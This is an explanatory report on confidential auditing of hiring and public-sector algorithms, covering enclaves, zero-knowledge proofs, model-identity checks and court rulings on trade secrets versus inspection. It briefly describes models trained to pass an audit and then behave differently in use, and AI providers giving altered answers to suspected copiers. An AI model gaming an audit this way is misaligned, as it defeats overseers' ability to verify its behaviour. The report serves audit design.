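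OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the 2024 trial did not meet its main goal, because neither side had brought a real secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in which both sides did. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts about hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The enclave, which used a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, hid the model's weights from the testers and the prompts from Google.

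AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because part of the model depended on private Google software that would have taken too much work to replace. Outsiders also could not rebuild the machine's operating system exactly, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation.

These compromises matter because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company the testers were hiding their prompts from. A hiring auditor would do better with a cloud provider that has no stake in the result.

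Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing as the main bottleneck. A regulator could speed up both by publishing a standard contract and a standard audit program, since most hiring audits calculate the same few figures.

### What enclaves cost, and how far to trust them

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes an early prototype that ran slowly. It used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics processor. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar unprotected processor and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore roughly doubled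 the cost, and the lack of a graphics processor accounted for most of the remaining difference.

Later tests found a much smaller performance loss from protection itself, though their estimates differ. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the loss on both ordinary and graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, and *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) sent short prompts to an H200.

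| Test | Hardware | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Ordinary processors | Under 10% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35–63% |

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in reporting small slowdowns. But even the largest slowdown in the table would hardly affect a hiring audit. A machine that loses 63% of its speed takes 2.7 times as long, so a ten-minute test would take 27 minutes.

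Security is the bigger concern. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that researchers have broken the latest enclave protections from all three chipmakers, which SecurityWeek identifies as Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

An attestation is therefore good evidence about what a machine ran, but the auditor should also ask who controls the machine. A vendor's own server room is a poor place for test cases that the vendor must not see. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. Anyone faking the result would then have to break all of it. But the secrets would be less safe, because one broken machine would be enough to leak them. That risk might be acceptable to a regulator worried mainly about false results, but probably not to a vendor worried about its weights.

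### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation on a model gave a certain result, without revealing the model. For example, a small hiring classifier might score applicants on accuracy ($x_1$) and speed ($x_2$), using secret weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. It recommends anyone whose score, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is at least 12.

The vendor first commits to the weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor cannot see inside, and the vendor cannot change the contents. One common kind uses two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, and a random secret number $r$:

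$$C(w) = g^{w}h^{r}$$

The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime number, which makes it infeasible to work backwards to $w$. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the auditor can combine the two commitments using an applicant's features:

$$C(w_1)^{x_1} \times C(w_2)^{x_2} = g^{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2}\,h^{r_1x_1 + r_2x_2}$$

The result is a commitment to that applicant's score. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the features are 4 and 2, the committed score is 14, but the auditor cannot see it.

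The vendor then makes a new commitment for each applicant, containing 1 if the model recommended them and 0 if it did not. It adds a short proof that every applicant marked 1 scored at least 12 and every applicant marked 0 scored lower. Multiplying the new commitments for all the women gives a commitment to the number of women recommended, and the vendor opens only this combined commitment. It does the same for the men. If the totals are 36 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio is 0.72. The auditor does not learn the weights or who was recommended. The groups must not be too small, since the total for a group of one would reveal that person's result.

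### What size of model is practical?

Systems built for real models use more general methods, but they also turn the model into arithmetic and check it against a commitment. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, timed proofs for simple classifiers on census data, and Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, used real US mortgage applications. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give times for language models. The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly comparable:

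| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 38 inputs | Predictions for 45,222 people | 5.4 seconds |
| Small neural network | Predictions for the same people | 40 seconds |
| Mortgage model | Gap in approval rates across 32,768 applications | 32 proofs, each under 4 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large | One input of 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds |

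For a simple classifier with a few dozen inputs, a vendor could prove the results for a whole year's applicants in minutes, and an auditor could check the proof in seconds. But the software that Uddin and colleagues used does not yet support boosted decision trees, a common type of model that combines many small trees into one score. A welfare model like Rotterdam's, with 500 trees, might therefore need a custom-built proof.

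Zhang and colleagues also handled a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, but they proved only an upper limit on the gap between groups, which is less useful than measuring the gap itself. They calculated the limit from the weights and some population averages, and it can be very loose. For one small classifier, the limit was 10.3 and the actual gap was 0.19, although a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. A regulator could not apply the four-fifths rule to a limit that loose.

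Methods for verifying a model's outputs are only beginning to be practical for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published methods take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, a 1,000-token résumé would take 20 seconds to 15 minutes. Testing one position with 780 applications would take four hours to eight days, and testing 100 such positions would take 18 days to more than two years.

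The time needed to produce a proof is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares zkLLM, a 2024 system, with the newer FlashProve, which needs about one-fiftieth of the time per parameter and token, partly because it runs on better hardware. But if a hiring tool is built on another company's language model, the vendor cannot produce the proof alone, because that company holds the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster check, but each use reveals some of the weights.

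A valid proof shows only that the arithmetic was right, so the data can still be wrong. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had distorted the approval gap they were measuring and caused a proof to fail. Bad data that does not make a proof fail could go unnoticed, so the auditor also needs some way to check the records.

The vendor must also commit to its model before it knows the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a vendor that knows the data in advance can train a model to pass the audit and then behave differently with new people. Using fresh test data for each audit prevents this.

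Uddin and colleagues leave the choice between enclaves and proofs to policymakers. Enclaves are faster and easier to set up, while proofs don't require trusting a chipmaker. The difference in speed hardly matters for a small classifier, so proofs look attractive if the auditor needs only a few fixed figures. An auditor who wants to follow up on unexpected results would be better off with an enclave or a supervised room, because each new question would need a new proof.

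### Is the audited model the one in use?

A vendor could give auditors a different system from the one employers use. An attestation does not prevent this, because it identifies the software in the enclave, not the software on the vendor's production server.

Before the audit, the vendor can file a hash of the model with a regulator. The hash should cover everything that affects the result, including filters, cut-offs and any instructions to a language model. If it covered only the weights, the vendor could raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the hash.

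The vendor then logs each update. Every entry contains the date, a hash of the new version and a hash of the previous entry, so deleting or backdating one entry would break the chain of hashes. Uddin and colleagues propose a similar record for banks. The regulator has to keep its own copy, since a vendor with the only copy could rewrite the whole log.

Even a complete log shows only which versions the vendor declared, not which one scored a particular applicant. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the production model in an enclave as well, so that each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and the audit result in a public log. But in their prototype, they had to compress the model to fit the enclave, which lowered its accuracy on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. If a hiring model were compressed this way, an audit of it might miss a disparity in the full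 model.

Cryptographic proofs can also let outsiders test a model without copying it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes OATH, a system in which the vendor commits to a model and proves that it is fair. An auditor can then demand proofs for a sample of live decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that sampling reduces the number of proofs from a million to 7,600.

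The simplest check needs no cryptography. The auditor takes a random sample of past applications, runs them through the audited model and compares the results with the scores the vendor recorded at the time. If a share $d$ of all the recorded scores would differ, the chance of finding at least one difference among $n$ applications is

$$1 - (1-d)^n$$

If 1% of the scores differ, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The auditor should compare scores rather than recommendations, because two different models will often reject the same person but will rarely both give that person a score of 0.4713. This method works well for a tool like pymetrics', whose scores are repeatable. A language model whose answers vary would need repeated runs and a statistical comparison.

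The vendor could also alter its records before the auditor sees them. Employers have their own copies of the recommendations they received, which the auditor can compare with the vendor's records. To make changes detectable, the vendor could give each applicant a receipt with a hash of their inputs and score.

Brundage and colleagues think that audits able to rule out significant deception are not yet feasible for the most advanced general-purpose models. A hiring classifier is easier to audit because it is much smaller and an auditor can rerun a whole year's decisions.

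### A worked example

Suppose a city requires an annual audit of a classifier that screens applicants for four jobs at one employer. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for each job without seeing the weights or learning who the applicants are. The vendor holds the model, the applications and the applicants' answers to a voluntary question about race. The audit could work as follows:

1. Before the year starts, the vendor files a hash of the model with the city. Every night it files a hash of that day's applications and scores, which carry an application number instead of a name.
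2. At the end of the year, the auditor writes the audit program using made-up records, and the vendor reviews it.
3. A university hosts the enclave. The auditor and the vendor each check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program.
4. The vendor uploads the encrypted model and records. The employer uploads its own list of application numbers and recommendations.
5. The program checks the model and the records against the hashes filed with the city. It looks for applications that are on the employer's list but missing from the vendor's records, then scores every application again and compares the new scores with the old ones.
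6. The program counts applicants and recommendations by job and race, and withholds the results for any job where a group has fewer than ten people. Only this table and a count of the mismatches leave the enclave.

The auditor might receive this table, with the last two columns calculated from the counts:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
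| Warehouse | 240 of 400 (60%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Customer service | 250 of 500 (50%) | 90 of 250 (36%) | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| Accounts | 120 of 300 (40%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| Legal | Withheld | Withheld | – | – |

The customer service model fails both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. If the hashes match, no applications are missing, and every new score equals the old one, the vendor can hardly argue that the auditor tested the wrong model. The vendor could still have entered false data during the year, before filing the nightly hash. The city could check for this by asking a few applicants to compare their receipts with the records.

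In a supervised room, the auditor could work directly with the numbered records and might notice problems that nobody had thought to program for. But a record without a name can still identify someone, for example if only one applicant for the legal job went to a particular college. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor would not have to upload the model. The vendor would still need to commit to the records, and someone would have to check them against the employer's list.

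To find out what caused the gap in customer service, the auditor could submit a second program to the enclave. It would rescore the applications several times, each time setting a different feature to the same value for everyone, and report each impact ratio. If the ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.95 when reaction time was held constant, reaction time would be the likely cause. The vendor may object that the answer reveals how its model works, and each further question would reveal a little more.

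## When must a trade secret give way to inspection?

An enclave can stop a vendor's model from leaking, but the vendor does not have to use one. It can call the model a trade secret and refuse access altogether, and a court may then have to decide whether the refusal is lawful. Judges in the US and Europe have often accepted that a few people can examine a secret under a duty of confidence, but they disagree about who has a right to examine it and how much the law can make a company publish.

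### What trade secret law protects

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is little known, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this definition in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). US law uses a similar test.

Trade secret law protects the holder against people who steal the information, or who use or disclose it in breach of a duty, but not against a rival who develops the same method independently or works it out by studying a product they bought lawfully.

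Disclosing a trade secret in confidence need not destroy it. If a vendor shows its model's weights to an auditor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, the weights do not become generally known, and the agreement is a reasonable step to protect them. Vendors already share secrets this way with employees and contractors. Publishing a secret is different because it cannot be undone once rivals have read it.

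A trade secret can also stay protected after a regulator receives it. EU data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy even after they leave. The AI Act imposes a similar duty. In the US, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release. State and city records laws vary, so a mandate that sends material to a city agency should specify whether the public can request it.

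Some of the information an auditor wants may not be a trade secret. A model's weights and training method probably qualify, but an impact ratio is less likely to. If a ratio of 0.72 became public, the vendor might lose customers, but rivals could not use the figure to build a better model. Applicants' records also need protection, mainly because they are private.

### The vendor's case

A hiring vendor may spend years finding out which features of a game predict good work. Patents offer limited help. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and a patent would publish the method anyway. Secrecy may therefore be the vendor's main protection. If the vendor spends $5 million on a method that a rival with the details could copy for $200,000, the rival could charge less and still profit. Other vendors would then have less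 reason to invest in new methods.

Auditors may also reveal a vendor's trade secrets to its competitors, because few people have the skills to audit a hiring model and those who do may advise rival vendors too. An auditor who has examined the features one vendor's model uses cannot forget them when consulting for another, even if they try to be scrupulous. The first vendor would struggle to prove that the auditor had passed anything on, and a small auditing firm might be unable to pay for the damage.

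These are good reasons to control who sees the model and what work they may do afterwards, but weaker reasons to refuse everyone, because vendors already rely on confidentiality agreements in the rest of their business. Pymetrics let university researchers read its source code and publish their findings, so at least one vendor considered the risk manageable.

### Secrecy in criminal cases

Some courts recognise a trade secret privilege, which lets a company withhold relevant evidence unless the other side shows a need for it. Rebecca Wexler (2018), a law professor, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege. Judges can already reject irrelevant or excessive requests and issue a protective order (a court order limiting who sees evidence and how they use it) for the rest. The privilege therefore mainly affects cases where it lets a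 company withhold relevant evidence that the court could have protected.

Wexler adds that trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from competing unfairly, and a defendant is rarely a rival. A privilege also requires the defendant to prove a need for a document they have never seen, which is hard to do.

If a vendor objects that its code could leak, a judge can reject a defense expert who works for a competitor, and can keep the code in one place if hundreds of defendants ask for it. Some risk of a leak would remain, but the defendant could go to prison if the software is wrong.

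#### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret.

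Wisconsin's supreme court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers used in the assessment, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool treated minority offenders. It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Loomis was not given access to the formula, and the judges ruled without seeing it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

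Checking the answers used in an assessment is useful, but it does not show how much each one affects the score. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (Wexler, 2017) describes a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board denied him parole. He could not show how much the mistake had changed his score, because the weights were secret.

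#### *State v. Pickett*

TrueAllele, a program sold by Cybergenetics, estimates how likely a DNA mixture is to include a particular person's DNA. Defendants who want to examine it face the same claim of secrecy, though it is not a sanctioning model. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court applied the trade secret privilege and overturned an order to disclose the source code, even though the trial judge had offered a protective order.

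In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result about the same program. Corey Pickett, who faced a murder charge, wanted an expert to examine the code before a judge decided whether the jury could hear the DNA evidence. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried a $1 million penalty for a leak. It also argued that reading the code would be impractical, because at ten lines an hour, the 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half working years.

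The court ordered access, under a protective order, to the code and to related material such as test records, bug reports and change logs. It asked defendants to show a specific need, and told judges to consider what the expert evidence supported, how precise the request was and how the company's secrets could be kept safe. Access to the related material partly addresses the objection that reading the code would take eight years, since an expert can use a bug report to find the lines worth reading.

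An earlier case shows that such inspection can find problems. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert examine the source code of a DNA program that New York City's crime laboratory had written. The expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The judge lifted the protective order the next year at the request of ProPublica, which published the code.

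#### Idaho's statute

Idaho passed a law in 2019 that settled this question for pretrial risk tools only. The builder's data and records, including those used to validate the tool, must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A party to a criminal case can review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Neither the builder nor the user can rely on trade secrecy to block a party's request for evidence.

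This goes much further than *Pickett*, because it gives the public access and doesn't require a defendant to show a specific need. An earlier version of the bill would also have required tools to be free of bias, but legislators removed that provision.

Nobody seems to have evaluated the statute's effects the way researchers evaluated those of New York City's audit law. The effects may be modest, because the factors and weights of some widely used pretrial tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment, are already public. The statute also does not cover tools that courts use only at sentencing, so it would not have helped someone in Loomis's position. A vendor that objects to these terms can stop selling in Idaho, and it would be useful to know whether any have.

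### A secret score for teachers

Houston's school district used a model from the software company SAS to score teachers by their students' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial.

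The judge reasoned that teachers had a protected interest in their jobs and no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Even the union's expert, who had seen more of the code than any teacher could, could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because each teacher's score depended on everyone else's and the district did not want to rerun the whole calculation.

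The judge did not order SAS to disclose anything to the teachers. He wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with a secret method that prevents a fair procedure, the proper remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

This approach addresses much of the vendor's complaint, because SAS kept its secret and lost only a use for it. It would also suit welfare agencies. But it depends on the constitutional duty of public bodies to follow a fair procedure, which private employers do not have. A rejected applicant also has no existing job to protect. Ending a model's use does not by itself help people who have already lost something because of it.

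### The European right to an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* arose after a mobile operator refused to give a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman the judgment calls CK. An automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it, but information the credit company later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company claimed a trade secret. A federal court ruled against the company in 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already told CK enough. When CK challenged that decision, a court-appointed expert concluded that she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores from the six months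 before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The court suggested that telling CK how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough. For the hiring applicant who scored 0.47, that could mean learning that a slightly faster reaction time would have raised the score to 0.52.

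If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body, rather than the company, then weighs the interests in the case, so CK did not automatically get the formula. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret was incompatible with EU law.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A vendor's score could therefore qualify if employers nearly always follow it, even when they make the final hiring decision themselves.

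CK could have learned more from the expert's list of scores than from an explanation, but the list might contain third parties' data, which the authority or court must also weigh.

### BOSCO: source code for a benefits program

Spain gives poorer households a discount on electricity. To check an application, an electricity company enters the person's details into BOSCO, a program provided by a government ministry. BOSCO returns a green or red flag, and the company must follow it. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the European free-software group FSFE, reports that about 1.5 million people qualified after the program arrived, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme. The government had also tightened the rules, so the drop alone does not show that BOSCO was wrong. But Civio, a Spanish watchdog group, said it had found errors, including the rejection of eligible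 widows.

In September 2018 Civio asked for the BOSCO program's specifications, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council allowed everything except the code, and the ministry handed over a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases. Two courts then upheld the government's refusal to release the code. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the official report behind the refusal, which warned that attackers could use the code to mine cryptocurrency or reach the Tax Agency's data.

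The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) overturned those rulings on 11 September and ordered the state to give Civio the code. The court accepted that copyright protects the program. But it gave much less weight to copyright's main purpose, rewarding creators and helping them recover their costs, because the state had written the program itself to serve the public. A red flag came without reasons, so people could not easily tell whether the program had made a mistake, and an automated mistake would recur in other cases. A description of the program was not enough to check whether its instructions matched the law.

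The government's experts had said that disclosing source code makes any program's security weaknesses more serious. The court answered that a risk common to all programs cannot justify refusal by itself, because otherwise nobody could ever obtain source code. It added that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early enough to fix them. The judgment does not resolve the empirical question of whether disclosure makes attacks easier.

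The Tribunal Supremo's ruling gives Civio a right to the source code, but does not necessarily give everyone else one. The court held only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* says the judgment requires transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights, which is true in a broad sense. The court also suggested precautions, such as a ban on sharing the code and a signed promise to limit its use, but its order did not impose any.

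It is unclear whether Civio has received the code. In February 2026, more than seven years after the request, FSFE described the order but did not mention a handover.

BOSCO also differs from Rotterdam's fraud model because it applied fixed rules, so a reader could compare its code with the regulation line by line. A statistical model's code may only load a file of learned weights and use them to calculate a result, and no regulation specifies what the weights should be. A court that followed the judgment closely could order release of the code but not the weights, which determine how the model scores people. A private vendor could also argue that its investment deserves more protection than the state's.

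Some legal scholars go further than the court. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations because, like regulations, they determine decisions in advance. Civio had similarly argued that copyright did not cover BOSCO because the program was in effect an official decision. The court rejected that argument and treated the program as a tool for applying the rules.

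### Would a US mandate take the vendor's property?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides to get permission to sell them, and objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of it and use it to assess rivals' products.

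The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

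Even for the middle period, the court did not block disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation. A legislature can therefore reduce the risk by announcing an access rule before vendors enter the market or release a new model. It should also be careful about promising secrecy that it may later want to withdraw.

*Monsanto* does not let a state demand every trade secret as a condition of doing business. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court called permission to sell pesticides a valuable government benefit but refused to treat selling raisins the same way. A hiring vendor would argue that selling its software, like selling raisins, is not a government benefit. A vendor selling to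 a welfare agency would have a weaker argument, because nobody has a right to a government contract.

Confidential inspection should be easier to defend than publication, because the vendor keeps most of the secret's value. A law that sent inspectors to a vendor's premises could still be challenged. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land, although it said ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings. In a 2015 case about police checks of hotel registers, it held that businesses must generally have a chance to contest an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. A mandate could meet that requirement with a quick hearing before a judge or regulator, much as EU law now requires for disputed secrets.

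#### xAI's challenge in California

A pending case may clarify how these rules apply to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, a few days before the law took effect. xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public".

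A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge found that xAI had the right to sue, but its property claim was too abstract to show that the information was a trade secret. The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI needed to explain why its position was different. Their compliance is some evidence that a summary need not reveal much, though companies can have different secrets.

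The law firm gives more weight to xAI's complaint that AB 2013 covers systems developed before California passed it. Under *Monsanto*, the timing matters because a company that had already built its system could not have taken the new duty into account.

xAI asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to reverse the decision on 18 November 2026. The court had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. A decision for xAI would threaten laws that require publication. It might have little effect on confidential audits, and even a win for California would concern brief summaries, not weights or source code.

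### Compelled speech

xAI also relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, courts are usually more lenient when a law requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own products. A company can still object that a disclosure is controversial, unjustified or too burdensome.

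The Ninth Circuit drew such a line in November 2026, in a dispute over California's climate disclosure laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A table of selection rates looks more like a report of a company's own emissions than a forecast of financial risk. A required essay on whether the company's hiring is fair would be easier to challenge. A vendor might also argue that publishing a ratio below 0.8 forces it to accuse itself of discrimination, so a law would be safer if it let the vendor add an explanation.

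The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, takes a different view of free speech. It argues that AI companies control information about systems that increasingly shape public life, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

This objection is weaker against inspection, because a vendor that gives an auditor access to a model has to provide information to the auditor but not to its customers.

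### What a protective order can do

A protective order lets a lawsuit continue without making a secret public. In US cases about software, the terms typically address specific fears:

| The vendor's fear | Usual term | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The expert works for a rival | The other side names its expert, and the vendor can object before the expert sees anything | The field is small, so strict rules may leave few experts |
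| Somebody copies the code | The expert reads it on an offline computer and can print only a few pages | The expert may be unable to run the model |
| Someone uses the secret elsewhere | The material is for this case only, and the other side returns or destroys it afterwards | The next plaintiff has to start again |
| Court papers reveal the secret | The court seals them and releases an edited version | The public cannot check the evidence |

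A judge can fine a person who breaks the order, or in serious cases jail them, which makes it stronger than an ordinary contract.

The strictest US orders let lawyers and experts see material that their own clients may not see. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court limit the number of people who see the documents, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. In a case about a risk score, that person might notice a wrong address in the file that a lawyer could easily miss.

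The plaintiffs' main problems in *Mobley v. Workday* were that privilege covered Workday's bias tests and that Workday did not control its customers' records. A protective order would not have solved either problem, because it limits what people can do with evidence once they have it.

### Publication and confidential inspection

None of these decisions required a private vendor to publish its model. *Pickett* gave an expert access under a protective order, and the EU ruling sends a disputed secret to an authority or a judge. The Spanish court ordered disclosure to a watchdog, but the state owned the program. An Idaho statute does require public access to private vendors' material, but it covers one narrow type of tool. The cases therefore support a legislature in requiring confidential inspection much more strongly than in requiring publication of weights or source code.

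Courts differ on whether inspection is necessary. A Wisconsin court found it enough that a defendant could check his answers, while a Spanish court found even a detailed description of the program insufficient. California and New Jersey courts disagreed about the same DNA software. European courts also differ on whether public code must be released. FSFE notes that a Dutch court refused to release the source code of a parliamentary app, though that app is for watching debates and isn't used to make decisions about its users.

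A court can order an inspection, exclude the evidence or, as in Houston, stop a public body from relying on a score that nobody can check. The constitutional duty of fair procedure does not apply to private hiring, so a US court would need another legal basis to do the same there. A private-sector job applicant can usually get access to the model only by suing and persuading a judge to order disclosure. Auditors and researchers who are not part of a lawsuit would need a statute granting them access.

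## Does access lead to theft, leaks or gaming?

Vendors and agencies fear that outsiders will copy the model, expose personal data or help people game the score, and that some auditors will be careless or dishonest. A court can order an auditor to keep a secret, but can punish a leak only after it happens. How serious these risks are depends on the type of access and on how many other people already have it.

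### Copying a hiring model

Query access can reveal some details of how a model works, and a small model is easier to imitate than a large one. An auditor who saw enough scores could probably build a reasonably good imitation of a simple hiring classifier.

An imitation of a vendor's model would usually be worth little. Because pymetrics fitted each model to one client's employees, a copy of an airline's model would not help a bank choose accountants. The copier would also lack the games, the reference group for the bias test and the contracts with employers. Copying would do more harm to a vendor that sells the same model to every client.

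The training method is more valuable, because a rival could use it to build models for any employer. It is also harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, notes that this kind of know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper is about advanced AI, but the same is true of a vendor's choice of game features.

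The best protection is to show each auditor only what their task requires, a rule that Charnock and colleagues call "least privilege". An auditor who calculates impact ratios needs the model's recommendations but not its training code.

### Copying a frontier model

The weights of a leading general-purpose model may be worth billions of dollars. A thief could run the model without paying for it and remove its safeguards.

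Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory of copying US models this way through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and resellers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation that did not involve breaking into any database.

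These copiers used the same access that any customer can buy, so an auditor who can only send queries adds almost nothing to the risk. The audit of 640,000 queries described earlier would equal only 4% of the 16 million exchanges, and answers such as "yes" or "no" to a résumé would be of very little use for training a rival model.

Defences against copying could harm audits more than audits harm security. The three agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusual patterns of use and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. A paired test could easily trigger these defences. The auditor would then unknowingly get altered answers and might report a bias that no applicant had faced. A mandate should require the company to exempt the auditor's account from these defences.

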